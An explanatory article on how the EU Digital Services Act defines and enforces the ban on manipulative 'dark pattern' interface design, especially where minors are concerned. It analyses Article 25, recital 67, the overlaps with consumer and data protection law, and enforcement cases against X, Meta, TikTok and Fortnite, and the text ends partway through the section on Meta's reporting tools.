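# Dark patterns under the EU Digital Services Act: how manipulative interface design is defined and policed where minors are concerned

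## What are dark patterns, and how does the Digital Services Act work?

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed choices. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation, bans online platforms from using such designs. It also requires platforms open to minors (people under 18) to keep them safe. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act against the largest services, and national authorities supervise most of the others.

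The term "dark patterns" is older than the DSA. Harry Brignull, a user-experience specialist with a doctorate in cognitive science, proposed it in *Dark Patterns* (2010), a blog post for fellow designers, as a name for interfaces that trick people into doing things they would not otherwise have done. Such interfaces are designed with care and a good grasp of psychology, unlike ordinary bad design, which comes from laziness or error. Brignull left out plain scams because he wanted examples from respectable companies. His own included budget airlines that slipped insurance into the basket, mailing lists that required a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe, and Facebook, which made it hard to move one's content out of public view. His website has since switched to "deceptive patterns", a change made, according to Deceptive Patterns, on the advice of a policy lab at the World Wide Web Foundation.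 The DSA's preamble uses the older term.

Such designs can spread without anyone setting out to deceive. Companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page to different users and keep the one that gets more sign-ups or sales. List Apart's *Dark Patterns* points out that a version that tricks people tends to do very well in these tests.

### Five designs a 13-year-old might meet

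Suppose a 13-year-old wants to leave a social network. Opening the account took one tap, but the "delete account" button sits several menus down under a heading that gives no hint of it. Designers call this obstruction. In a recent case involving Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the company's tools for reporting illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has promised to cut this to two.

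On another app, the child signs up and finds the box for a public profile already ticked. Nothing on the screen is false, and one tap would untick the box. The design works because most people leave default settings alone.

When a user asks to switch off notifications, a third app offers two buttons, "Keep me in the loop" and "No, I don't care what my friends are doing". This is usually called confirmshaming, the name Capel uses in *Dark Patterns*, a set of university lecture slides. In the Meta case, the Commission objected to "emotionally manipulative" wording in the reporting process, including messages that suggested consulting a lawyer before filing a report.

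Another example is the countdown timer. A game offers a costume for ten more minutes, with a clock running beside the price. The clock hurries the child even if the offer really ends at zero, and if it restarts at ten minutes, the deadline is also false.

Finally, a messaging feature counts how many days in a row two friends have written to each other, and resets to zero if either misses a day. The child knows exactly how this streak works and may enjoy it, but it encourages the child to come back more often. Infinite scroll, autoplay and frequent notifications have a similar effect. Features that encourage compulsive or excessive use are usually called addictive design.

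These designs influence children in different ways. The restarting clock gives the child a false belief. The buried button, the preset profile and the guilt-laden prompt make one option harder or less pleasant to choose than the other, without changing what the child believes. The streak prolongs use but doesn't push the child toward any particular decision.

The difference matters legally because Article 25 of the DSA, which bans dark patterns, applies most easily to deception. The Commission relied on it in December 2025 against the social network X, whose blue checkmark looked like proof of a verified account although users could get one without verification. Steering falls under Article 25 only where it materially impairs a user's choice, which is a question of degree. For prolonged use, the Commission relied on other articles in its case against TikTok. Its preliminary findings of February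 2026 on infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations rest on Articles 34 and 35, according to *The Commission takes the lead*, a review of enforcement by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Those articles require only very large services to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks to society that include harm to minors and to mental well-being. An authority that objected to a streak in an app with 20 million EU users would therefore need another legal basis.

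Some scholars prefer a broader term for this reason. In *Deceptive Design and Minors*, Leiser uses "deceptive design" for the whole range of manipulative practices, including those hidden in algorithms, and argues that the legal definitions mostly cover the part users can see.

### Which services the Act covers

The DSA applies to intermediary services, which carry or store other people's information, and gives some types of service more duties than others. It covers companies based outside the EU if they have a substantial connection to it, for example by targeting customers in a member state. An internet access provider, which only transmits data, has the fewest duties. A hosting service, such as a cloud storage company, stores information at its users' request and must also give people a way to report illegal content and give reasons when it removes something.

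An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads its users' information to the public. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives social networks and marketplaces as examples, and defines "the public" as a potentially unlimited number of people. A group counts as public only if it automatically admits everyone who registers, without a person selecting members. A newspaper with a comments section generally isn't an online platform, because the comments are a minor feature of another service. Private messaging is also excluded, but WhatsApp is on the Commission's list of very large platforms because of its Channels, which broadcast to anyone who follows them.

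Both the ban on dark patterns and the specific duty to protect minors, in Article 28, apply only to online platforms. A single-player game in which players publish nothing, for example, is not an online platform, so a complaint about a misleading countdown in its shop would have to rely on general consumer law.

Article 19 exempts platforms run by micro and small enterprises, which are firms with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The exemption covers both Articles 25 and 28, so neither applies to a small company's platform, even one popular with children. The platform must still meet the Act's duties for hosting services. A service that the Commission has designated as very large cannot use the exemption, however few people it employs.

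That designation is the top layer and applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population (EU Law Analysis, 2026). These services must assess their systemic risks every year, take measures against them, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission's list, updated on 6 November 2026, contains 28 designated services, three of them search engines. The adult site Stripchat lost its designation in May 2025 after its user numbers fell below the threshold. ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox joined the list on 31 August 2026 and, according to PPC Land (2026), have until the end of December to comply with the extra duties.

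The Act began to apply in stages. According to European Sources Online, it entered into force on 16 November 2022, and the Commission designated its first services on 25 April 2023. *Digital Services Act Decoded #1*, by Knoke, Riede and colleagues, notes that most of those services had to comply in full from August 2023. The Act has applied to all other services since 17 February 2024.

### Who supervises whom

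Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises compliance with the DSA. A company normally answers to the coordinator in the country of its main EU establishment. That puts TikTok, Meta, YouTube and X under the Irish authority, and Snapchat under the Dutch one. A company with no establishment in the EU must appoint a legal representative in a member state, which is how Roblox also came under Dutch supervision.

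Only the Commission can enforce the duties on systemic risk against very large services. Under Article 56, both the Commission and the national coordinator can enforce the duties that very large services share with every other platform, including the ban on dark patterns and the protection of minors. The national coordinator can do so only while the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement.

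Two Dutch investigations show how this works in practice. In September 2025 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets, working with the Commission, began investigating the illegal sale of vapes to minors on Snapchat. That work became part of a Commission investigation in March 2026. In January 2026 the authority opened its own case on Roblox over violent content and harmful contacts involving minors, seven months before the platform was large enough for the Commission's list. The law firm Loyens & Loeff expected the Roblox case to take about a year.

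The Act also requires member states to let national authorities fine providers up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, the same maximum that applies to fines imposed by the Commission.

### The steps of a Commission case

A case usually starts with a **request for information**. A company has no legal duty to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual income or turnover if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the Commission issues the request as a formal decision, it can also penalise the company for not replying. A request does not imply a breach. YouTube has received five since November 2023, and the Commission has not opened proceedings against it. Outsiders can rarely tell why only some requests lead to further action. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), which traces the X case, calls the process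 substantially opaque because so few of the legal documents are public.

The **opening of proceedings** means that the Commission suspects an infringement but has not yet established one. Once proceedings open, national coordinators lose their power to act on the same suspected breach. The Commission can order interim measures if users face an urgent risk of serious damage, and the company can offer commitments. The investigation has no deadline.

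If the investigation supports the suspicion, the Commission sends **preliminary findings**, its formal statement of the suspected breaches. The company does not yet have to change or pay anything. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission's press release of 3 December about scam advertisements, explains that Meta may examine the investigation file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, on which the national coordinators sit. A company cannot normally challenge preliminary findings in court, because EU judges treat them as a preparatory step with no binding effect.

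A case can then end in **commitments**, which are specific changes the company promises to make. The Commission makes them binding and closes the case without finding a breach. Meta, for example, promised a two-click reporting route in response to preliminary findings of October 2025. It has four months to carry this out under the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, announced on 30 November 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its turnover for breaking a binding commitment, and may also reopen the case.

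The alternative is a **non-compliance decision**, the only step at which the Commission makes a final finding of a breach. The Commission orders the company to comply and may fine it up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover, in proportion to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the infringement. If the company does not comply, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company that has broken the rules specific to very large services must also submit an action plan to fix the breach. Temu, a shopping platform, had three months to produce one, and the Commission accepted it in October 2026.

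The Commission's list of cases shows three fines so far:

| Company | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | 5 December 2025 | €120 million |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 28 May 2026 | €200 million |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 20 July 2026 | €550 million |

These cases took between 19 and 28 months from opening to fine. The Commission can also handle parts of one investigation separately. In the AliExpress case, it accepted binding commitments on some points on the same day it issued preliminary findings on others.

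A company can challenge a non-compliance decision before the **General Court** of the EU, and appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can annul the decision, and they can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision. The case over X's fine is the first to reach this stage. According to the notice *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the action of 16 February 2026 asks the court to annul the decision or, failing that, all or part of the fine. In September the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported the Commission's reply that it was ready to defend its position in court.

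## How does the Digital Services Act define a dark pattern?

Article 25 of the DSA contains the binding ban on dark patterns but never uses the term. Recital 67, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, uses the term, defines it roughly and lists examples. A recital creates no duties by itself, but judges and regulators use recitals to interpret the articles, and they have little other guidance on what counts as a dark pattern.

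### The ban in Article 25(1)

In a single sentence, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Digital Services Act forbids providers of online platforms to "design, organise or operate" their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that "otherwise materially distorts or impairs" users' ability to make free and informed decisions.

The ban applies only to online platforms. It doesn't cover search engines, even very large ones, or the small firms that Article 19 exempts. It protects every "recipient of the service", which means anyone who uses the platform, including a child with a free account or a shop that sells through a marketplace.

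Article 3 of the Act defines an online interface as any software, including a website, part of a website or a mobile app, so a single pop-up can count as one. The verbs are broad too. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), they can cover interfaces that algorithms adapt to each user on the basis of personal data. If that is right, it somewhat weakens Leiser's objection that the legal definitions mostly cover what users can see.

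An interface deceives users when it gives them a false belief. The blue checkmark for which the Commission fined X is an example.

Manipulation is harder to identify because the Act doesn't define it. The sentence lists it alongside deception, so it presumably covers designs that contain nothing false but work through guilt, fear or habit. The button labelled "No, I don't care what my friends are doing" fits that description. A charity advert showing a sad dog also fits to some extent, but few people would want to ban it, and the Act provides no test for distinguishing it from the button.

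A platform can also breach Article 25 if its design "otherwise materially distorts or impairs" users' ability to make free and informed decisions, for example by putting the "delete account" button several menus down. It is unclear whether deception and manipulation must also have a material effect. The word "otherwise" suggests that they must, because it implies that both are forms of material distortion. On that reading, an app that claims twelve of a child's friends are online when only eleven are would not breach Article 25, though it would if deception is a separate ground without that threshold.

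The decision can be about something other than money, such as choosing a privacy setting, reporting a post or closing an account. But the definition does require a decision, which makes it hard to apply to addictive design. If a child watches one autoplayed video after another, the app may never offer a choice. One possible answer is that continuing to watch is itself a decision, and that autoplay impairs it by removing the natural moment to stop.

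### What recital 67 adds

*DSA Recital 67* describes dark patterns as practices that materially distort or impair users' ability to make autonomous and informed choices, "either on purpose or in effect". A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to trick users, which matters for designs that emerge from A/B tests. Herbiet (2025), in *Dark Patterns and Privacy Rights in the Digital Age*, says dark patterns can also come from poor design choices and oversight, and argues that a design which leaves users worse off should count as malicious whatever its maker intended.

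Herbiet would exclude designs that steer people towards protecting their privacy from the definition, because these benefit the user. Article 25 contains no such exclusion. The recital gives the idea some support, since it associates dark patterns with decisions that have negative consequences for the user. But a platform that lied to children to get them to choose a private profile would still be deceiving them.

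The recital also applies the word "materially" to dark patterns as a whole, which strengthens the view that trivial deception is not enough. But it says platforms should not be "deceiving or nudging" users, while Article 25 does not mention nudging, which can be as mild as listing one option first. Because a recital cannot extend the binding text, a nudge is unlawful only if it amounts to deception, manipulation or a material impairment of choice.

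The recital's examples match some of the five designs a 13-year-old might meet better than others:

- **The buried "delete account" button** matches closely. The recital lists making some choices more difficult or time-consuming than others, and making cancellation "significantly more cumbersome" than signing up.
- **The guilt-laden prompt** is probably a non-neutral presentation of choices, although the recital's own illustration is about giving one option more visual or auditory prominence.
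- **The restarting clock** deceives the child about a purchase, which the recital also mentions.
- **The preset public profile** is a weaker case. The recital refers to default settings that are "very difficult to change", and one tap changes this one.
- **The streak** has no counterpart. The nearest example is an exploitative design that directs users to actions that benefit the provider but may not be in their own interests.

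The list is not exhaustive, so the last two designs could still be dark patterns. Under the recital, platforms may still offer new services directly to users, and legitimate practices that comply with EU law, for example in advertising, are not dark patterns in themselves.

### The three practices in Article 25(3)

Article 25(3) allows the Commission to issue guidelines on how the ban applies to specific practices, and names three:

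- giving more prominence to certain choices when asking the user for a decision;
- repeatedly asking for a choice that the user has already made, especially through pop-ups that interfere with the user's experience;
- making it harder to end a service than to sign up for it.

These practices are not automatically illegal. Article 25(3) only lists what the guidelines may cover, so a regulator who objects to a brightly coloured "Accept" button must still show that it deceives or manipulates users or materially impairs their choice. The article's wording on cancellation is also broader than the recital's, because cancelling need only be more difficult than signing up, not significantly more cumbersome.

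The Commission could settle questions like this by issuing guidelines under Article 25(3). It had issued none when it fined X in December 2025, more than three years after the Act entered into force, and it appears to have issued none since. Its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are based on Article 28. Like those, guidelines under Article 25 would not be binding, but they would show platforms how the Commission intended to apply the ban.

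### The exception for consumer and data protection law

Article 25(2) exempts "practices covered by" two older EU laws from the ban in the first paragraph. These are the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the general law of 2005 against misleading and aggressive business practices towards consumers, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the general law on personal data. The scope of the exception depends on what "covered" means.

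The UCPD bans unfair commercial practices in three ways. Annex I lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. Articles 6 to 9 ban misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead the average consumer to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. Article 5, a general clause, covers other conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' behaviour.

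Some wording in the UCPD, officially *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), resembles Article 25. Under the directive's definition of material distortion, a trader must appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and thereby cause the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not have made otherwise. Article 25 has an equivalent of the first requirement but not the second, so its wording does not require a regulator to show that a user would have acted differently.

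Which law applies also determines who can act and how large the fine can be. National authorities and courts enforce the UCPD, mainly where the consumers live, and the Commission can only coordinate them. In coordinated cross-border cases, member states must set the maximum fine at 4% or more of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned. Under the DSA, the Commission can itself act against a very large platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

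EU law normally lets overlapping rules apply side by side. The UCPD gives way to a more specific rule only when the two conflict, and the Court of Justice held in *Wind Tre* that rules conflict only when they impose incompatible obligations that leave the business no discretion. Article 25(2) departs from that approach because it makes the DSA's ban on dark patterns inapplicable wherever another law covers the practice.

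#### A wide or a narrow exception

Some legal scholars read the exception broadly, taking the UCPD to cover every commercial practice directed at consumers, whether or not the practice is unfair. The wording supports this, since the legislators wrote "covered" rather than "prohibited". On this reading, Article 25 would mainly protect business users, plus consumers in non-commercial dealings. For example, it would protect a shop misled by a marketplace's interface but not a 13-year-old misled by the same marketplace. This is an odd result for a law that names consumer protection among its aims (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, 2022).

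On the narrow reading, the UCPD covers only the practices it prohibits, and Article 25 applies to the rest. Supporters can point out that the directive applies to "unfair" commercial practices, so it does not cover fair ones. The Commission's staff lean towards this reading. Their working document describes the exception as applying to practices "already covered and prohibited" by the UCPD, and calls Article 25 a "safety net" for other practices.

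The narrow reading lets Article 25 cover more designs, but to use it against a design aimed at consumers, the Commission would first have to conclude that the design is lawful under the UCPD. Oddly, a platform could then defend itself by arguing that it had broken consumer law. The most harmful designs, which are the most likely to breach the UCPD, would go to national authorities, where the maximum fine can be lower. The narrow reading may also leave few designs for Article 25, because the general clause in Article 5 of the UCPD is meant to catch what the more specific bans miss.

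The Commission does not apply either reading consistently. In March 2025 the EU's network of consumer authorities found that the maker of Star Stable, an online horse-riding game, had pressured children into buying in-game content, in breach of the blacklist. The Commission staff document says such findings "could also give rise to actions under Article 25" against online platforms. Under both readings, however, Article 25 should not apply to a practice that the blacklist already prohibits. The document makes a similar suggestion about the confusing screens in Meta's "pay or consent" model, which consumer authorities were already examining. In the X decision, the Commission applied Article 25 without discussing the overlap.

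#### Is scrolling a transactional decision?

A broader reading of the UCPD can narrow the scope of Article 25. The Court of Justice has long treated more than the purchase itself as a transactional decision. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission issues updated guidance* notes that the Commission takes the term to include any decision a consumer makes about a purchase, even entering a shop. The guidance, which the Commission adopted on 17 December 2021, extends this to online decisions. According to the staff document, a trader who influences a consumer's choice to scroll through content may also be affecting a transactional decision.

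If so, consumer law covers infinite scroll even when the child buys nothing. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* goes further, arguing that the UCPD already prohibits interfaces that use data and behavioural traits to keep people engaged, either as undue influence or under Article 5. The paper gives the DSA a "merely complementary" role.

Combined with the wide exception, the guidance would leave Article 25 almost no role in cases about addictive design. With the narrow exception, Article 25 would still apply to scrolling features that the UCPD permits. But the guidance does not bind the courts, and the staff document that reports it also suggests that some personalised experiences on social media may not be commercial practices at all. Articles 28, 34 and 35 of the DSA have no such exception, so they are a safer basis for a case about scrolling.

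#### The GDPR and the unsettled boundary

The same problem is more acute with the GDPR, because almost everything a social network shows its users involves processing personal data. If the GDPR "covers" every design that uses such data, Article 25 applies to very little. It would be more workable to treat the GDPR as covering only designs that affect a decision about the data itself, such as whether to consent to its use.

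By November 2025, the Court of Justice had not ruled on dark patterns under either the UCPD or the DSA, although national courts had, including a Dutch court in a case against Meta. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2025) that the bans share an objective but differ in scope and enforcement. The report drew on 97 survey responses from authorities, companies and civil society groups, who listed dark patterns among the areas where they found the overlap between EU laws unclear. *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture* (Jakubek, 2026) examines the same uncertainty across consumer law and the DSA. The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer protection law, would add a new ban.

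### By whose standard?

An adult may see through a design that fools a 13-year-old. Whether it is a dark pattern then depends on whose reaction counts.

Under the UCPD, the normal benchmark is the average consumer. If a practice targets a particular group, the benchmark becomes the average member of that group. The UCPD also gives additional protection to people who are especially vulnerable for reasons such as age. The law firm Wiggin (2022) reports that the 2021 guidance treats vulnerability as "dynamic and situational", so an adult can also be vulnerable in a particular setting.

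Article 25 refers only to "the recipients of their service" and does not say which recipients to consider when judging a design. Some commentators would use the average user. In an app made for children, that would be a child, but on a general social network it would probably be an adult, so a design that misled only the youngest users might be allowed.

There is a good argument against that result, because minors are recipients of the service too, and Article 28 requires platforms open to them to ensure a high level of safety. It would be strange to judge a screen that many 13-year-olds see by its effect on a 35-year-old. But this argument relies on the purpose of the Act, and a platform facing a large fine could fairly object that Article 25 does not specify which users to design for. The choice of benchmark also affects the evidence, since half of the 13-year-olds tested might misunderstand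 a button that hardly anyone misunderstood in a test with a cross-section of users.

The UCPD has a weakness where children are concerned because, as Leiser points out, the law doesn't consistently class them as consumers in every digital environment they use. Article 25 avoids this problem because a child only has to be a user of the platform.

### Similar wording in other EU laws

Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) found no official legal definition of dark patterns that extends beyond online platforms. Several EU texts nevertheless restrict manipulative interfaces, each for its own purposes:

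| Text | Who it addresses | Which decisions it concerns | Main wording on design |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small firms | Any decision by a user | Deceives, manipulates, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs |
| UCPD | Traders dealing with consumers | Transactional decisions | Misleading, aggressive, or contrary to professional diligence |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | Gatekeepers | Choices and rights under that Act | Non-neutral choices, or an interface that subverts users' autonomy |
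| Data Act, Articles 4 and 6 | Firms that hold or receive data from connected products | Choices and rights concerning that data | Similar to the Digital Markets Act; Article 6 adds coercion, deception and manipulation |
| Data protection board's guidelines | Social media platforms | Decisions about personal data | Designs that aim to influence users into unintended, unwilling or potentially harmful decisions |

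The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital companies, applies only to "gatekeepers". Tech Policy Press' *Do the DSA and DMA Have What It Takes* explains that gatekeepers must meet thresholds that include 45 million monthly users. The Act bars them from designing interfaces that undermine the choices it gives people, such as the choice of a different browser. The Data Act similarly protects people's choices about data from products such as smartwatches. Neither Act bans manipulation in general, but both are more concrete than Article 25 in one respect, because the regulator starts with a specific right and asks whether the design makes it unduly difficult to use.

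The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its guidelines in February 2023. Its definition, as Herbiet quotes it, covers interfaces that "aim to influence" users, often against their interests and in favour of the platform's. Read literally, this definition requires a purpose, whereas recital 67 also covers designs that distort choice only in effect. The difference may matter less than it seems, because the guidelines interpret the GDPR, and a company can breach the GDPR's consent rules unintentionally.

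### A worked example: six screens and a sad mascot

A 13-year-old wants to leave a social network that has 20 million users in the EU. Signing up took one tap, but leaving requires going through six screens. The third shows the app's mascot crying. On the last, "Stay" is already selected, so a child who just taps "Continue" keeps the account.

The network is an online platform too large for the small-firm exemption, the app is an online interface, and the child is a recipient of the service. The remaining question under Article 25(1) is what effect the three features have. The six screens make leaving harder than joining, a practice that both the recital and Article 25(3) mention. The mascot contains no false statement, so it would have to count as manipulation. The preselected "Stay" comes closest to deception, because a child who taps "Continue" at the end of the process may well believe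 that the account is gone.

The regulator would then have to decide whether the impairment is material, and the company's own records would help. If 40% of children who start the process give up before the sixth screen, but only 5% give up on a two-screen version in an A/B test, the extra screens are clearly having an effect. Some children may have quit because they changed their minds, but comparing the two versions would account for most of those cases.

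Only then does the exception come in, and the result depends on what the child is trying to leave.

If the child is cancelling a paid subscription, the UCPD is the obvious law to apply. Ending a contract is a transactional decision, and Article 9 treats onerous or disproportionate barriers to termination as a sign of an aggressive practice. Under the 2021 guidance, according to Wiggin, leaving should be as easy as subscribing, and a breach doesn't require intention. It is less clear whether the crying cartoon mascot counts as undue influence. EUbusiness quotes the directive's definition, which requires the trader to exploit a position of power to apply pressure in a way that "significantly limits" the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The mascot may not do that alone, though it adds to the pressure of the other screens. If the whole process is unfair under the UCPD, Article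 25 does not apply on either reading of the exception. If a consumer authority finds the process irritating but lawful, a case under Article 25 is possible only if the exception is read narrowly.

**If the child is withdrawing consent to the use of location data**, the GDPR applies. It requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, so a design that takes one tap to consent and six screens to withdraw fails the test, and nobody has to show manipulation. The data protection board's guidelines cover all three features, under the names "longer than necessary", "emotional steering" and "deceptive snugness" (a preselected option that favours the platform). A data protection authority would handle the case, and Article 25 would again not apply on either reading.

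**If the child is closing a free account**, the position is much less clear because no money changes hands. If staying on an advertising-funded service counts as a transactional decision, as the Commission's view of scrolling suggests, the UCPD covers the process. The wide exception would then exclude Article 25, while the narrow one would exclude it only if the process were unfair. If it doesn't count as a transactional decision, the UCPD does not apply and Article 25 can. The GDPR may still be relevant, because people who close an account often want their data erased too. A regulator could assess the erasure request under the GDPR and the obstacles to closing the account under Article 25.

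## Which designs have regulators and courts ruled to be dark patterns?

Five cases show how authorities have applied these definitions to real interfaces. Three arose under the DSA and concern users of all ages. The other two concern children and are based on the GDPR and consumer law, which take precedence under Article 25(2).

| Design | Authority | Law that did the work | About minors? | Outcome |
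|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's paid "verified" checkmark | European Commission, December 2025 | DSA, Article 25 | No | Final decision with a €45 million fine for this breach; X has gone to court |
| Facebook and Instagram feed setting that resets | Amsterdam District Court, October 2025 | DSA, Articles 27 and 38, with support from Article 25 | No | Interim order, upheld in March 2026; Meta has gone to the Supreme Court |
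| Facebook and Instagram reporting tools | European Commission, October 2025 | DSA, mainly the duty to offer simple reporting | No | Preliminary findings, then binding commitments; no finding of breach |
| TikTok's privacy pop-ups | Irish data protection regulator, September 2023 | GDPR | Yes, ages 13 to 17 | Final decision by the regulator; €345 million for the whole case |
| Fortnite's item shop | Dutch consumer authority, 2024 | Consumer law | Yes | Fines of €1.125 million, upheld in January 2026 |

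### X's paid checkmark

Twitter introduced its blue checkmark in 2009 to stop people impersonating celebrities. Applicants had to confirm their identity, and the company checked that the account belonged to the person or organisation it named. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and within two weeks the company was selling the same badge for $7.99 a month. Impostors used it to pose as the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly, among others, and Twitter paused the feature after two days. It returned in December with extra conditions, such as a confirmed phone number and an account at least 90 days old.

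In its *Commission Decision* (2025), adopted on 5 December, the European Commission objected mainly that X kept the badge but dropped most of the checks behind it. Clicking on the badge still displayed "This account is verified", yet anonymous and fictional accounts could qualify, and the Commission calculated that X's staff spent at most 53 to 79 seconds on each application. Users could choose to prove their identity with an official document, but the only visible difference was the letters "ID" in the pop-up.

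Other features made this worse. X ranked subscribers' replies higher without telling readers that payment was the reason. Users had to click three times to reach a separate help page explaining what the badge meant. Competitors used similar badges with stricter checks, so users had good reason to trust the symbol. Meta's paid version, for example, requires a government photo ID.

The Commission concluded that X deceived users into believing it had meaningfully vetted these accounts. This made it harder for them to judge whether an account was authentic and reliable. In one case the Commission cites, a customer of a travel booking service complained on X about a missing refund, and a fake account with a checkmark replied and tried to defraud them.

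X objected that nobody makes a decision by looking at a badge, and that the Commission was stretching Article 25 to cover anything that shapes a user's impression. The Commission replied that people on a news and information service do decide whether an account is genuine. It also argued that because Article 25(2) leaves commercial practices to the UCPD, the "decisions" in Article 25 must include more than economic ones. This broad reading is useful in cases involving children, many of whom never buy anything on a social network. It may also help a regulator argue that continuing to watch is a decision, although letting the next video play often takes no conscious thought, unlike judging whether an account is real.

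The Commission used the exception only to support that argument. It did not examine whether the UCPD covers the checkmark itself, which X sells to consumers by subscription.

The decision leaves open whether deception alone breaches Article 25, because the Commission found both deception and a material effect on users' choices. The Commission accepted that the article should not burden design elements of minor relevance to how a service works and how people use it. The checkmark was central because X promotes itself as a source of news. Under this approach, an app that overstated the number of a child's friends online by one would probably not breach Article 25.

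The checkmark accounted for €45 million of the €120 million fine. The rest was for X's advertising archive (€35 million) and its restrictions on researchers' access to data (€40 million). The Commission considered the checkmark breach "particularly serious" in nature because it harmed users directly, and because Article 25 is one of the few provisions in the Act that prohibit a specific behaviour. It treated the law's novelty as a mitigating factor. Musk is personally liable for the fine, jointly with three of his companies.

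The Commission told X to stop calling accounts "verified" without a reliable process for verifying them, explain the badge more clearly and prominently, end the misleading boost to subscribers' visibility, and publicise the changes. It did not order X to check anyone's identity. X had 60 working days to explain how it would comply and 90 to end the breach.

The court challenge, still pending in September 2026, consists of three actions, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. X's Irish company and X Holdings brought one, X.AI Holdings another, and Musk the third.

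### A feed setting that reset itself

Facebook and Instagram normally choose what to show people by profiling them, which means using data about their behaviour to predict what will interest them. Article 38 of the DSA requires very large services to offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, and Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users select and change their preferred option easily. Meta offered a chronological feed, but the apps went back to the profiled one whenever the user closed them or moved to another section. A teenager who wanted the chronological feed therefore had to select it again each time.

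In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom joined other groups in a complaint to Ireland's regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In September it sued Meta in Amsterdam, using a fast-track procedure because Dutch elections were due the following month.

The court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October 2025. As *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains, the court reasoned that choosing the non-profiled feed takes a deliberate action, so a user who then moves from the home page to the video section has not deliberately reversed that choice. It held that making users choose repeatedly is incompatible with the wording of Article 27(3). It also found the repetition contrary to Article 25 because it leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy.

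The Amsterdam court found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38, which gave it something definite to enforce, a choice that users are entitled to make. Article 25 helped to explain why the resets undermined that choice. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) says the court "deemed" non-persistent settings a dark pattern, which is a fair description of its reasoning. The design also resembles a practice named in Article 25(3), repeatedly asking users for a choice they have already made. Meta's version was arguably worse, since the apps reversed the choice without asking.

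The court ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice across sections and sessions. It also ordered the company to put the option where people could easily find it, and cited the comments section, where users can switch with a direct tap, as a model.

Meta's response was mostly about procedure. It argued that any order should lapse after the elections and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that, together, these claims meant Meta would never have had to comply. Meta also said the issue was one for the Commission and European regulators, not national courts. Fabbri considers this legally unsound, because private lawsuits are one of the ways the DSA can be enforced. Still, relying on national courts creates a practical problem, since Dutch users now have a different interface from people elsewhere in the EU, and a court in another country could rule differently.

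The original deadline was two weeks. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal then extended it to 31 December, as reported in EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit* (2025). Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, well after the elections that had justified the urgency. About 4% of users still had the old interface until at least mid-March, which Meta put down to bugs and other technical problems.

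One day before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew every objection except the procedural ones, mainly its claim that the case was not urgent. The appeal court upheld the order on 10 March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty for non-compliance to €10 million. Meta then went to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had not ruled by the end of July.

A win for Bits of Freedom in the Supreme Court would leave the order in place, and Fabbri thinks it could set a significant precedent across the EU. But the Supreme Court only checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, and with Meta's other objections gone, it may never need to consider whether a resetting feed is a dark pattern. If it doesn't, the main authority for calling it one would still be an interim judgment from a court of first instance.

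### The tools for reporting illegal content

Three weeks after the Amsterdam judgment on Facebook and Instagram, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that the two apps also did not give users a simple way to report illegal content or an effective way to challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

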